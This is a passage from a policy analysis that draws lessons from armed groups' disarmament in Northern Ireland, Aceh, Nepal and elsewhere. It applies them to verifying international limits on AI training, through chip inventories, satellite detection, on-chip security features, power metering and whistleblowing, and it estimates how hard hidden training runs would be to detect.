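On 9 February 1996, sixteen days after the Mitchell report came out, the IRA exploded a lorry bomb in London's Docklands. It killed two people and ended the ceasefire. On 28 February the two governments called on the IRA to restore the ceasefire and announced that all-party talks would begin on 10 June. Republicans could conclude that the bomb had got them a date for talks after 17 months of ceasefire had failed to. However, in January Major had offered an election as a route to talks.

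The sequence does not prove that the British demand caused the bombing. An attack of that size takes time to prepare, so the IRA may have decided on it before Major responded to the report. Some of its members might have gone back to violence whatever the British government did. But the outcome matched the Irish government's 1995 warning that a long stand-off over weapons would wear away the ceasefire.

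Sinn Féin won a record 15.5% of the vote in the May 1996 elections, but the talks opened without it because the IRA had not restored its ceasefire. Five days after the talks opened, an IRA bomb destroyed much of the centre of Manchester. By early February 1997 the other parties had held 61 plenary sessions without reaching a settlement.

Tony Blair's Labour government took office in May 1997. London and Dublin still wanted some weapons disposed of during the talks, but they said that the issue should not block negotiations, according to a paper published by the Quill Project, an archive of negotiations. The IRA renewed its ceasefire on 20 July. The British government concluded from its intelligence that IRA attacks had stopped, and invited Sinn Féin to join the talks on 9 September. The entry conditions were now a ceasefire that the government could observe for itself and a commitment to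 the six principles.

Adams affirmed the Mitchell principles that day. The *Draft Summary Record of Opening Plenary Session* (1997), held in CAIN, Ulster University's archive on the conflict, lists no unionist party in attendance. The Independent's *IRA puts a bomb under peace talks* reported that, days later, an IRA spokesman said the IRA "would have problems with sections of the Mitchell principles" but was not a participant in the talks. The statement exposed a weakness in the pledge, since the party that made it did not formally control the guns. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if the government that signed it could not answer for the laboratories that own the chips.

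The principles did have some force. The largest unionist party joined the talks in mid-September. In January 1998 a small loyalist party left when it faced expulsion over killings by its allies. In February, after the police blamed the IRA for two killings, the governments excluded Sinn Féin for a little over two weeks. Both came back, and on 10 April the parties reached the Good Friday Agreement, which set up a government shared between unionists and nationalists.

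No group had disposed of any weapons by then, so Mitchell's compromise of disarming during the talks had failed too. The agreement only required the parties to use any influence they had to achieve disarmament by May 2000. That wording made it possible to sign the agreement but left the new institutions to deal with the IRA's weapons. The British government suspended the power-sharing government in February 2000, ten weeks after it took office, because the IRA had not begun to disarm. The unionist first minister, David Trimble, resigned over the same issue in July 2001.

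### The sealed arms dumps

The Independent International Commission on Decommissioning, chaired by de Chastelain, had been working since 1997. It had no power to search for or seize weapons, and in December 1999 it reported that decommissioning "cannot be imposed" (CAIN, 1999).

In May 2000 the IRA offered the smaller step of letting two foreign statesmen inspect some of its arms dumps and recheck them regularly. The inspectors were Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, who had led the African National Congress's negotiators in South Africa. They first took advice from specialists who had inspected arms elsewhere. *Report on the First Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps* (Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa, 2000) stated that the dumps held a substantial amount of weapons and explosives, and that nobody could use these without the inspectors detecting it. The inspectors found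 no tampering when they returned in October 2000 and May 2001.

The inspectors did not explain how they had secured the dumps. The IRA had driven the inspectors there in a vehicle with blacked-out windows, according to the Mail & Guardian. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the visits had produced a detailed list of weapons, the government cited the assurance that nobody could use the weapons undetected (Hansard, 2000).

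The IRA agreed to leave the weapons in certain dumps sealed and let inspectors check the seals. It kept the weapons and could have broken the seals, so it had surrendered nothing, but each visit that found the seals intact gave some evidence that it was keeping its promises. Because the IRA chose which dumps to show, the visits established nothing about any others. Inspecting a sealed warehouse of AI chips would likewise establish nothing about chips kept elsewhere.

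### Disposal without an inventory

The IRA disposed of some weapons in October 2001, April 2002 and October 2003. The commission watched each time but revealed very little. After the third event, de Chastelain would describe the weapons only as light, medium and heavy. Trimble thought this was too little to convince unionists, and a planned political deal collapsed the same day.

De Chastelain explained the problem two years later, in CAIN's *Transcript of Press Conference given by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2005). He had urged the IRA to be more open, because people doubt what they cannot see. But he did not think the IRA would have disposed of any weapons without confidentiality. Some IRA members rejected any suggestion of defeat, and would give up their weapons only if nobody could use the event to humiliate them. The secrecy that made disposal possible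 therefore also made it harder for people to believe that the weapons were gone.

The last disposals took place in September 2005, after the IRA had formally ended its armed campaign. De Chastelain and his colleague Tauno Nieminen, a Finnish brigadier, handled every weapon. Two clergymen, one Methodist and one Catholic, also watched the disposals. The commission found that its inventory matched estimates from the British and Irish security forces, and it believed the IRA had disposed of its entire arsenal (reprinted in The Irish Times, *IICD report*).

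The commission had several reasons for believing that the IRA had kept nothing back. The IRA had told it so. Much of the ammunition was loose and in many different sizes, as if gathered from scattered hiding places. The security forces had also reported that IRA members were scouring the country for weapons. The commission's count agreed with the security forces' estimates, but these were ranges, so agreement was a weak test. If the security forces had estimated 800 to 1,200 rifles (invented figures) and the commission had counted 900, the IRA could have hidden none or 300. De Chastelain accepted that the commission had "no way of knowing for certain" whether the IRA had kept some weapons. Other weapons had gone to breakaway groups, or been lost when the only person who knew their location died.

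The clergymen saw the same events as the commission, so they could confirm its account, but they had no independent way of finding a hidden arms dump. They were useful because each side of the community had someone it might believe if it did not believe the commission's three foreign members. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), by then the largest unionist party, had wanted photographs, but the IRA refused. Within months the commission had to look into allegations that the IRA had kept some weapons.

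In 2005 de Chastelain said that the two governments would get the inventories once all the groups had finished, but the governments never received them. In 2011 the British minister for Northern Ireland announced that the commission had decided not to hand them over (Paterson, in *Written Ministerial Statement Final Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*). The US State Department keeps the records. The commissioners feared that publishing the details could provoke attacks on groups that had disarmed and discourage others from giving up weapons. These reasons are defensible, but people who had accepted secrecy in 2005 because they expected an inventory later did not get one. Parties to an AI agreement could avoid this by settling in advance who will see the inspectors' records and when.

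The DUP entered government with Sinn Féin in May 2007 without having received photographs or an inventory of the IRA's decommissioned weapons. The main loyalist groups finished disposing of their own weapons in 2009 and 2010.

The IRA gave up no weapons while Washington Three was in force, and the condition delayed talks with a party whose participation was essential to an agreement. There is still a case for pressure. The IRA first disposed of weapons a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made its American supporters much less tolerant of armed groups. It finished disarming after a bank robbery and a murder, both blamed on its members, had isolated Sinn Féin. By then Sinn Féin was winning elections and stood to lose much more than in 1995 if the IRA kept its weapons. This suggests that pressure can work once a party has gained something from the political process, which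 is difficult if the pressure consists of keeping that party out.

### Aceh and Nepal

Disarmament went faster in Aceh, a province of Indonesia where rebels had fought for independence since 1976. In a deal Ahtisaari mediated in August 2005, the rebels agreed to hand over 840 weapons and demobilise 3,000 fighters in four stages before the end of the year. At each stage, the Indonesian government would withdraw some of the soldiers and police it had brought in from elsewhere. Neither side had to move far ahead of the other, and each could stop if the other did. Monitors from the European Union and five Southeast Asian countries decided whether each weapon counted. They accepted 840 of the 1,018 weapons the rebels presented and rejected the rest.

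Negotiators had set the total of 840 weapons, so monitors could easily check that the rebels had met it, but this did not show that the rebels had no others. Conditions in Aceh were also unusually favourable. The rebels had lost ground militarily, and the tsunami of December 2004 had killed well over 100,000 people in the province and brought in foreign governments and aid agencies.

Nepal's Maoist rebels kept legal possession of their weapons while they entered politics. Under agreements reached in late 2006, they moved into camps and locked their weapons in containers. They kept the keys, and the United Nations monitored the containers with cameras and alarms. The national army locked up the same number of weapons on the same terms. The Maoists entered parliament in January 2007, as weapons storage began, and joined the government in April. The army did not take over the camps until 2012.

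Nepal also shows that a party may declare too much. The UN registered 3,475 weapons and accepted 19,602 people as Maoist fighters, more than five for each weapon. This could have meant either that the Maoists had hidden weapons or that they had inflated the number of fighters. In a video that surfaced in 2009, the Maoist leader told his followers that they had inflated the number and had really had only 7,000 to 8,000 fighters. More fighters meant more places in the camps, more allowances and a stronger claim to posts in the national army. A country might also exaggerate its stock of chips if an agreement required everyone to cut by the same percentage.

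### The PKK and Gaza

In Turkey, the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) has taken the largest steps in the peace process before receiving any legal guarantee. It had fought the Turkish state since 1984, in a conflict that killed about 40,000 people. In February 2025 its imprisoned founder, Abdullah Öcalan, called on it to disarm and dissolve. The PKK declared a ceasefire within days and announced its dissolution in May. In July, thirty fighters burned their weapons in front of cameras in northern Iraq, and in October the group announced it was withdrawing its forces from Turkey.

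The legal changes came more slowly. PKK leaders wanted laws that would let fighters return home without prosecution and give Öcalan more freedom. Turkish officials wanted confirmation of disarmament first. In February 2026 a parliamentary commission approved a report that recommended legal reforms, but tied them to official confirmation that the PKK had laid down its arms. That leaves verification to one of the parties, whereas in Northern Ireland a commission independent of both sides verified disarmament.

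The PKK burned thirty weapons at a public ceremony, a tiny part of an arsenal. By contrast, the IRA may have destroyed all its remaining weapons in its last disposal, but very few people saw it.

The American plan for Gaza, published in September 2025, borrowed its disarmament language from the Northern Ireland peace process. It called for Hamas and other factions to place their weapons permanently "beyond use" through an agreed process of decommissioning, verified by independent monitors. The plan did not make disarmament a condition of the ceasefire, which began on 10 October. Hamas first released its remaining living hostages in exchange for Palestinian prisoners, while Israeli forces partially withdrew. The UN Security Council endorsed the plan in November. In January 2026 the United States declared that the second phase, which includes disarmament, had begun, although Hamas had not agreed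 on a method.

Leaving disarmament to the second phase made the ceasefire and the exchange possible, but it also left a dispute over who would go first. Israel would not withdraw fully while Hamas was armed, and Hamas would not disarm without an end to the occupation and a path to a Palestinian state. Borrowing terms from Northern Ireland does not recreate the conditions that made them workable there. By the time the IRA finished disarming, it had kept its main ceasefire for eight years, and its political allies had already served in government under a settlement that voters had approved.

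### Commitments from groups that cannot sign treaties

Armed groups cannot join treaties, which are open only to states and some international organisations. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines therefore left out many of the people who were laying them. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation founded in 2000, offers these groups a substitute called a Deed of Commitment. The group's leaders, Geneva Call and the canton of Geneva sign the deed, and the canton keeps it. The first deed committed groups to a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Later ones cover child protection, sexual violence and health care.

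A group that signs the deed agrees to give its fighters the necessary orders, punish those who disobey, report on what it has done, and accept monitoring, including visits by Geneva Call. The deed does not change the group's legal status, which matters to governments because they often fear that any agreement with rebels will make the rebels look legitimate. The group also does not have to end its war. The PKK signed the mine ban in 2006 and went on fighting Turkey for nearly two decades.

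Some signatories of Geneva Call's deeds have taken steps that outsiders could count. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, destroyed more than 20,000 stockpiled mines between 2006 and 2019. This is weak evidence that the deeds change behaviour in general, because groups choose whether to sign, and those with little use for mines have the least reason to refuse. Geneva Call also depends on governments for access to contested territory, and its main sanction is to publicise a breach, which may deter groups that care about their reputation but will not deter others. For AI, the deeds are mainly useful as a precedent for binding actors that cannot ratify a treaty, such as companies, without waiting for their governments.

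### Splinter groups and spoilers

The Irish government feared that demanding that the IRA give up weapons would split it. The IRA split anyway in autumn 1997, when opponents of the peace process left to form the Real IRA after Sinn Féin had accepted the Mitchell principles. The Real IRA bombed Omagh in August 1998, killing 29 people. The easier entry condition may still have kept the split small, since most of the IRA's members and weapons stayed with Adams.

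Stephen Stedman's *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997) is the standard account of spoilers, which it defines as leaders and parties who believe that a negotiated peace threatens their power, worldview or interests, and who use violence to undermine it. Some spoilers are inside the process and have signed an agreement they mean to break, while others are outside it. Stedman also sorts them by what they want. Limited spoilers have specific grievances that a settlement could meet. Greedy spoilers expand their demands when they see an opportunity. Total spoilers want complete power, and no offer will satisfy them.

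A mediator can offer concessions to a limited spoiler, but concessions will encourage a greedy spoiler and be wasted on a total one. A total spoiler has to be defeated or marginalised. Stedman based these conclusions on cases from Angola, Cambodia, Mozambique and Rwanda. In Angola, Jonas Savimbi's rebels signed a peace agreement in 1991 but kept much of their army intact, then went back to war when they lost the 1992 election. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge refused to disarm, and the UN held the 1993 election without them.

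Critics object that a mediator often cannot tell which type a leader is until the process has succeeded or failed. Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major argued in *The Perils of Profiling* (2007) that opportunity matters more than character, because a leader with ambitious aims will settle for less if he is too weak to get more. On this view, Savimbi returned to war because he still had an army and little stood in his way. This supports checking disarmament before an election that one side may lose, but not demanding it before talks.

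Spoilers can also succeed without being strong. *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), by Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter, models a government that negotiates with moderates while extremists on the moderates' side carry out attacks. The government cannot tell whether the moderates were unable to stop an attack or did not try. The stronger it thinks they are, the more likely it is to conclude that they allowed the attack and to abandon the deal. The Northern Ireland peace agreement survived the Omagh bombing partly because Sinn Féin condemned the attack and the bombers had publicly broken with the IRA. An AI agreement could face the same uncertainty if a private company carried out an illegal training run, because other governments would have to decide whether the company's government had failed to detect it or had knowingly allowed it.

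### What the statistics add

In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Virginia Page Fortna tested whether the terms of a ceasefire affect how long it lasts. She studied 48 ceasefires in wars between states from 1946 to 1997 and scored the strength of the measures in each. She then used a hazard model, which estimates the risk that war will resume at any given time if it has not resumed already. Stronger agreements lasted longer, even after she accounted for other influences on peace, such as how decisively the war had ended, how destructive it had been and how the two sides' power compared. She singled out demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions to settle disputes as effective, but not limits on arms.

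Fortna's later book on civil wars, *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), estimated that peacekeepers reduce the risk of a return to war by more than half. The effect builds up over time. If peace has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 35% chance of lasting ten years. Cutting the yearly risk to 5% raises that chance to about 60%.

*Built-in Safeguards and the Implementation of Civil War Peace Accords* (2017), by Madhav Joshi, SungYong Lee and Roger Mac Ginty, examines whether parties carry out the agreements they sign. It uses data from the Peace Accords Matrix on 34 comprehensive agreements signed between 1989 and 2012. The matrix scores how far the parties have implemented each provision in each of the ten years after signing. The study examined three safeguards: temporary power-sharing, a procedure for settling disputes, and a way to verify compliance. It found that agreements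 with these safeguards were implemented at higher rates.

With only 34 agreements, the size of any effect is hard to estimate precisely. If half of them had a certain safeguard and scored 20 points higher on average, and scores within each half typically varied by 25 points around their mean, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 37 points. Ten yearly scores for each agreement add less information than they seem to, because an agreement that does well in one year usually does well in the next. Fortna's ceasefires have a related problem, since several involve the same rivals.

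Selection is harder to deal with. Parties that already intend to keep the peace may be more willing to accept monitors, in which case monitored agreements would last longer even if the monitors achieved nothing. In a hypothetical set of 100 conflicts, 60 are easy and 40 are hard, and peace lasts in 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. Monitors have no effect, but they go to 45 of the easy conflicts and 15 of the hard ones. Peace then lasts in 42 of the 60 monitored conflicts (70%) and 22 of the 40 unmonitored ones (55%), a gap of 15 percentage points that is entirely due to which conflicts received monitors.

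Selection can also work the other way. Fortna found that after civil wars peacekeepers tend to go where peace is least likely to last, so simply comparing places with and without them would underestimate their effect. She controlled for the difficulties she could measure, but nobody can control fully for how much the leaders wanted peace, which is what an entry condition is meant to reveal.

In both the statistics and the cases, successful agreements tend to have outside monitoring and a forum for disputes. In Aceh, the monitors ruled on disputed weapons before either side could use them as a reason to stop. In Northern Ireland, the IRA broke off contact with the commission after London suspended the shared government in February 2000, but the commission stayed in place and the IRA resumed contact within months. These cases cannot independently confirm the results from the Peace Accords Matrix,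 because the accords in Northern Ireland, Aceh and Nepal are among the 34 it covers.

These studies also cannot test the demand to disarm first. Fortna's ceasefire data begin once the fighting has stopped, and the Peace Accords Matrix includes only conflicts that produced a comprehensive agreement, so it omits any conflict in which a precondition prevented talks altogether. To estimate the effect of preconditions, a researcher would need to compare conflicts in which one side set them with similar conflicts in which neither did, including all those that never reached an agreement. Without that comparison, the case against Washington Three rests mainly on what happened in Northern Ireland, where the British government kept the condition for more than a year and received no weapons.

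## Engineering studies of how AI limits could be checked

Inspectors could check and count AI chips much as monitors in Aceh did with rifles, but most proposed agreements limit what chips compute, which inspectors can't see by looking at them. Engineers have therefore tried to work out what traces a forbidden training run would leave and how a verifier could find them. Most of this work is designs and estimates.

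To compare the proposals under one rule, suppose that parties must declare every training run above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and let a verifier monitor it. To cheat, a party would have to carry out a run this large without the verifier noticing.

### The size of a secret run

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but during training it spends much of its time waiting for data. If it performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run needs

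(5 × 10²⁶) / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds,

or about 14.5 million chip-days. Finishing in 100 days takes about 145,000 chips. A party that diverted 10,000 chips would need almost four years.

Developers' own projects are roughly this size. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. At the H100 rate above, 100,000 chips would perform 5.2 × 10²⁶ operations in five months, though OpenAI's chips may well be faster. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reportedly told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

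These numbers will change as algorithms improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability halves every year. After three years, a developer could match the original model with 6.25 × 10²⁵ operations, which 10,000 chips could perform in six months. The run would fall below the threshold, so it would not break the rule. The parties could lower the threshold, but the verifier would then have to monitor many more sites.

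Growth in hardware has a similar effect. Gan points out that if compute keeps growing during a pause that everyone respects, a secret project could reach the frozen frontier sooner, even though neither side's AI has become more capable. If a party's stock of chips doubles every year, a training run that would take 100 days at the start of the pause would take 25 days two years later.

Distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model, reduces the need for large sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Twenty-nine such sites could complete the reference run in 100 days if the distance between them did not slow training. In practice it would, but Harack and colleagues assume the slowdown will be small and conclude that verification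 has to cover small data centres too.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues organise verification into six layers. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use devices outside the chips: network taps that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public records as less robust supplements.

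They argue that any one of the six layers could verify compliance by itself if states built it fully, so a system with all six would have plenty of redundancy. They base this conclusion on published research and 18 expert interviews. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but this is still far from a working system. They expect that a determined state could get around the chip features and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress.

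Most of the layers assume that the verifier knows where the chips are, so finding them comes first.

### Chip inventories and supply-chain records

An inventory of chips would start with the parties' declarations. Inspectors would visit each declared site, count the chips there and install cameras so that nobody could remove any unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately, because it requires access rather than new technology.

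A verifier could track each new chip from the factory to an approved site, because few companies supply the memory and equipment needed to make advanced AI chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest circuits.

Chips already sold are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* uses figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the total. According to the paper, investigators could probably trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. At the rate above, a million chips could complete the reference run in about two weeks.

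Governments could do better than Epoch, which looked only for large facilities and had no power to demand documents. Fithian notes that AI chips are expensive equipment, so companies normally report buying them to the tax authorities. Tax records are therefore a good way to find chips that belong to ordinary companies, but they are less useful against a government that controls its own tax office. An inventory also has to be very accurate, because 145,000 chips are only 0.7% of 20.2 million.

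Chips could also report their locations. A server at a known place sends a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,500 km from the server. The check would reveal little else about the chip, but anyone who extracted the key could use it to answer from somewhere else. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that exporting countries could introduce checks on chips' locations, users and uses within about a year.

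### Remote sensing

Analysts can use satellite images to look for a data centre's cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a site stands out.

A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a test in which software examined satellite images and found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a small sample, but one would expect smaller sites to be harder to detect because they can use ordinary cooling equipment.

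Electricity records provide some evidence of where data centres are, because a data centre's power use stays fairly steady while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily, so a steady load of 10 megawatts is a reason to look closer but doesn't show that a site is used for AI.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the access they require. Governments can use satellites, customs records and financial intelligence without the suspected state's permission, so they could start using them before negotiations. Inspections need that state's consent, and automatic reporting by chips needs rules on how manufacturers build the chips. A treaty could still make satellites more useful by forbidding parties to interfere with them, as START did.

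### On-site inspection

An inspector inside a data centre can count chips, see how cables connect them, and compare the equipment with the declaration, but can't tell from this what the chips are computing. Inspectors can still make some uses impractical. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

Their most promising example is a limit on communication between chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange updates to its internal numbers, whereas chips that answer written questions send only text. Inspectors could divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups.

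For a model with a trillion internal numbers, a full update might take up 2 terabytes, and a thousand-word answer about 6 kilobytes. A link limited to one megabyte a second could deliver more than 150 such answers every second but would need 23 days to send one update. Inspectors would only have to check the cables and network equipment, so the owner would not have to reveal any code. Training methods that exchange less data would make this limit less effective.

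If inspectors still have doubts, the owner can switch the chips off, and inspectors can check that they stay off. *How to Catch a GPU* treats a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, which is largely why it considers known sites a manageable problem. The drawback is that the owner also loses every permitted use of the chips.

### Security features in chips

Security features built into chips could let owners keep using them while a verifier checks what they run. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting unapproved software. Confidential Computing, which some Nvidia chips already offer, isolates a program from the rest of the machine and produces an attestation, a signed record of what ran. The verifier could compare these records with the owner's declaration without seeing the model.

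This layer could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, according to Baker and colleagues, but it has severe security problems. The chip is in the physical possession of its owner, which may be a government with skilled engineers. The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer, which might have built in a secret way around the protections. Chips without secure features might need to be replaced.

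Another option is a meter that counts operations inside the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that H100s already have such counters. But engineers designed these to find faults, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware, so they would be weak evidence against a determined cheat. A proposed alternative would spread 10,000 small blocks across the chip, each counting down a licensed allowance of computation. At fewer than 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, so the main obstacle is security rather than size. Because no chip can resist every attack, Ansari suggests requiring only that tampering leave visible signs, as the IAEA does for its equipment.

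### Attached devices and repeated computation

One advantage of devices outside the chip is that inspectors could add them to chips already in use. The simplest is a power meter, which lets the verifier estimate how much computation the site's electricity could have supported and compare that with the declared work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone set only a weak limit on hidden computation. Under the most favourable conditions, which include repeating the declared work, the limit falls to about 6% of a machine's declared capacity. A meter may be better at identifying the type of work, since *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter could detect training hidden in declared inference.

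Network taps provide much more information, and the verifier can combine them with sampled re-computation. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and immediately gives the verifier a digital fingerprint of each copy, which would no longer match if the copy were changed later. The verifier picks some intervals at random. For each one, a separate cluster loads the copy from the start of the interval, repeats the training with the declared code and data, and checks the result against the next copy and the data from the taps.

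If a developer falsifies 1% of the 100,000 intervals in a run, a verifier that repeats 300 intervals chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the false ones. Repeating 300 intervals takes 0.3% of the original computation. For the reference run, that is about 435 chips working for 100 days.

Both governments would have to trust the cluster that repeats the work, because it would handle the developer's model and data. Chips do not always produce exactly the same result twice, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences without letting a cheater exploit them. A developer might also declare code and data that it designed to pass the test, an even harder problem that Baker and colleagues list as open.

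The verifier can then do compute accounting. It calculates how much the site's chips could have computed, subtracts the work it has confirmed, and checks whether the remainder is enough for a violation. If a site could complete the reference run in 100 days and the verifier can't explain 6% of the computation, the site might be hiding 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is far below the threshold, but seventeen such sites could hide a whole run between them, so the verifier has to add up the remainders across all of each party's sites.

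### Staff interviews and whistleblowing

People can report things that no device would record, such as the existence of a second data centre. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people shared $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money.

Secrets become harder to keep as more people know them. If each of 200 employees has a 1% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, and they decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. With 20 employees, the chance is 18%. A government would choose the most loyal staff and could threaten them and their families, so the real chances might be much lower.

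Regular interviews help when a government tries to stop its staff from contacting the verifier. Wasil and colleagues suggest interviewing employees in person, and inspectors can compare the answers to find contradictions. These methods need little new technology, so they are ready now, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state.

### How the layers cover each other's gaps

How much it helps to combine layers depends on how a party cheats. If a developer declares a training run but understates its size, repeated computation and power readings could reveal the difference. If it disguises training as inference at a known site, the network taps could show traffic that does not fit the declared work. If the manufacturer has put a backdoor in the chips, a separate device from another manufacturer might reveal that the chips' records are false. An employee might report that someone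 has bypassed a sensor, and the sensors keep working even if no employee comes forward.

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which is probably too optimistic if a state is acting in secret. The same government would control the building that holds the devices and the security service that watches the staff. Checks based on taps and on sensors might both depend on the same trusted cluster. The six layers therefore give less protection than six independent tests with the same error rates, and each layer gives outsiders another chance to learn secrets.

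Coverage is also uneven, because attached devices can only monitor chips that inspectors have found. Future chips might stop working without a renewed licence, but this would not affect the millions already sold. To find a hidden site, the verifier has to rely on people, intelligence agencies, satellites and gaps in the inventory.

### Proving that no hidden site exists

How much a hidden site matters depends on the threshold. The draft treaty on superintelligence sets its ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the reference threshold. The times below assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

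| Hidden chips | What is visible outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A container with ordinary cooling units | 289 days | 396 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | A very large industrial site | 7 hours | 145 days |

A single site that satellites are likely to miss would need more than four years to complete a run forbidden under the reference rule, but hardware in a shipping container could complete one forbidden under the draft treaty in less than ten months. Any claim that states can verify an agreement on AI therefore needs to specify the threshold.

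*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that as thresholds fall, finding hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. Known chips remain just as easy to monitor. If a party deliberately disguises its sites, the paper concludes that a verifier cannot completely rule out even one with 100,000 chips, though a site that size would be hard to hide. The estimate that satellites can find sites with 10,000 chips or more rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

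A party could also divide the reference run among fifteen hidden sites with 10,000 chips each, but each site would add to the risk of discovery. If the verifier had a 20% chance of finding each site, independently of the others, the chance of all fifteen staying hidden would be only 3.5%. The risk would be lower if the party had found a disguise that worked and used it at every site.

If every new chip goes to a monitored site, hidden stocks can't grow after an agreement begins. The search for existing chips therefore matters most at the start. This is a reason to make a full chip declaration a condition of joining, and to give inspectors time to check it before the limits take effect.

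### How soon verification could be ready

Estimates of when states could verify an agreement range from almost immediately to the 2030s. Much of the disagreement is about how much access inspectors would have.

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that verifying many agreements was probably feasible even if governments needed it very soon, although most of the methods they examined needed years of research. They assume strong political will and would let inspectors into data centres when better technology is not available. Harack and colleagues allow about five years of serious effort, partly because they want a system that could also cover secret work by armies and intelligence agencies. These organisations would not let inspectors look around freely, so the plan needs special hardware in each data centre and a jointly checked facility that can process confidential data. If governments accepted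 intrusive inspections, much of the difference between the two estimates would disappear.

Ansari is more pessimistic about timing. He rates 20 hardware methods and finds that those a treaty needs most, such as metering inside chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that on-chip methods would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. Old chips have to leave service before a feature in new chips becomes common. Attached devices avoid that delay, and Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

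Ansari also worries that chip production will spread to more countries during those years, so governments could lose control over supply before the hardware is ready. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that production will stay concentrated for some years. Whether governments can wait for better technology depends heavily on which view is right.

In October 2026, a working paper by more than two dozen researchers proposed a different approach, called a hardwired pause. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which would run existing models efficiently but restrict operations that training requires. Manufacturers could also build one approved model permanently into a chip. Governments would phase out the older chips as inference-only ones became available. The pause might last ten years.

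Three of the authors argued in Mint that such a pause is feasible and that states could sustain it. Their main reason is that a violator would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to train a model well beyond today's frontier, and would have to convince everyone that the chips were being used for something else. Fithian adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. He also says that the tools for checking existing chips are still in development and will probably take time to become reliable.

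The plan has an advantage over an ordinary pause because the number of chips that can train models would fall instead of growing, which would slow the process Gan describes. But the authors assume that a violation will remain large in scale, whereas Harack and colleagues assume rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across many sites. If Harack and colleagues are right, a ten-year pause would be much harder to verify in its last years than in its first. The authors acknowledge that the pause's length depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient, and that countries may not sustain it without a good census of existing chips.

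Inference-only chips may also help a party cheat on an agreement. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and developers train it on the results. A party might run the attempts on permitted chips and need fewer forbidden ones for the training, unless the permitted chips could run only approved models.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is less confident about detection. It has said that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). The two positions are partly compatible. A building with 145,000 chips is easier to find than most missile silos, but an analyst cannot tell from a photograph whether the chips are training a model, whereas a silo's purpose is clear from a photograph.

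### Verifying limits on research

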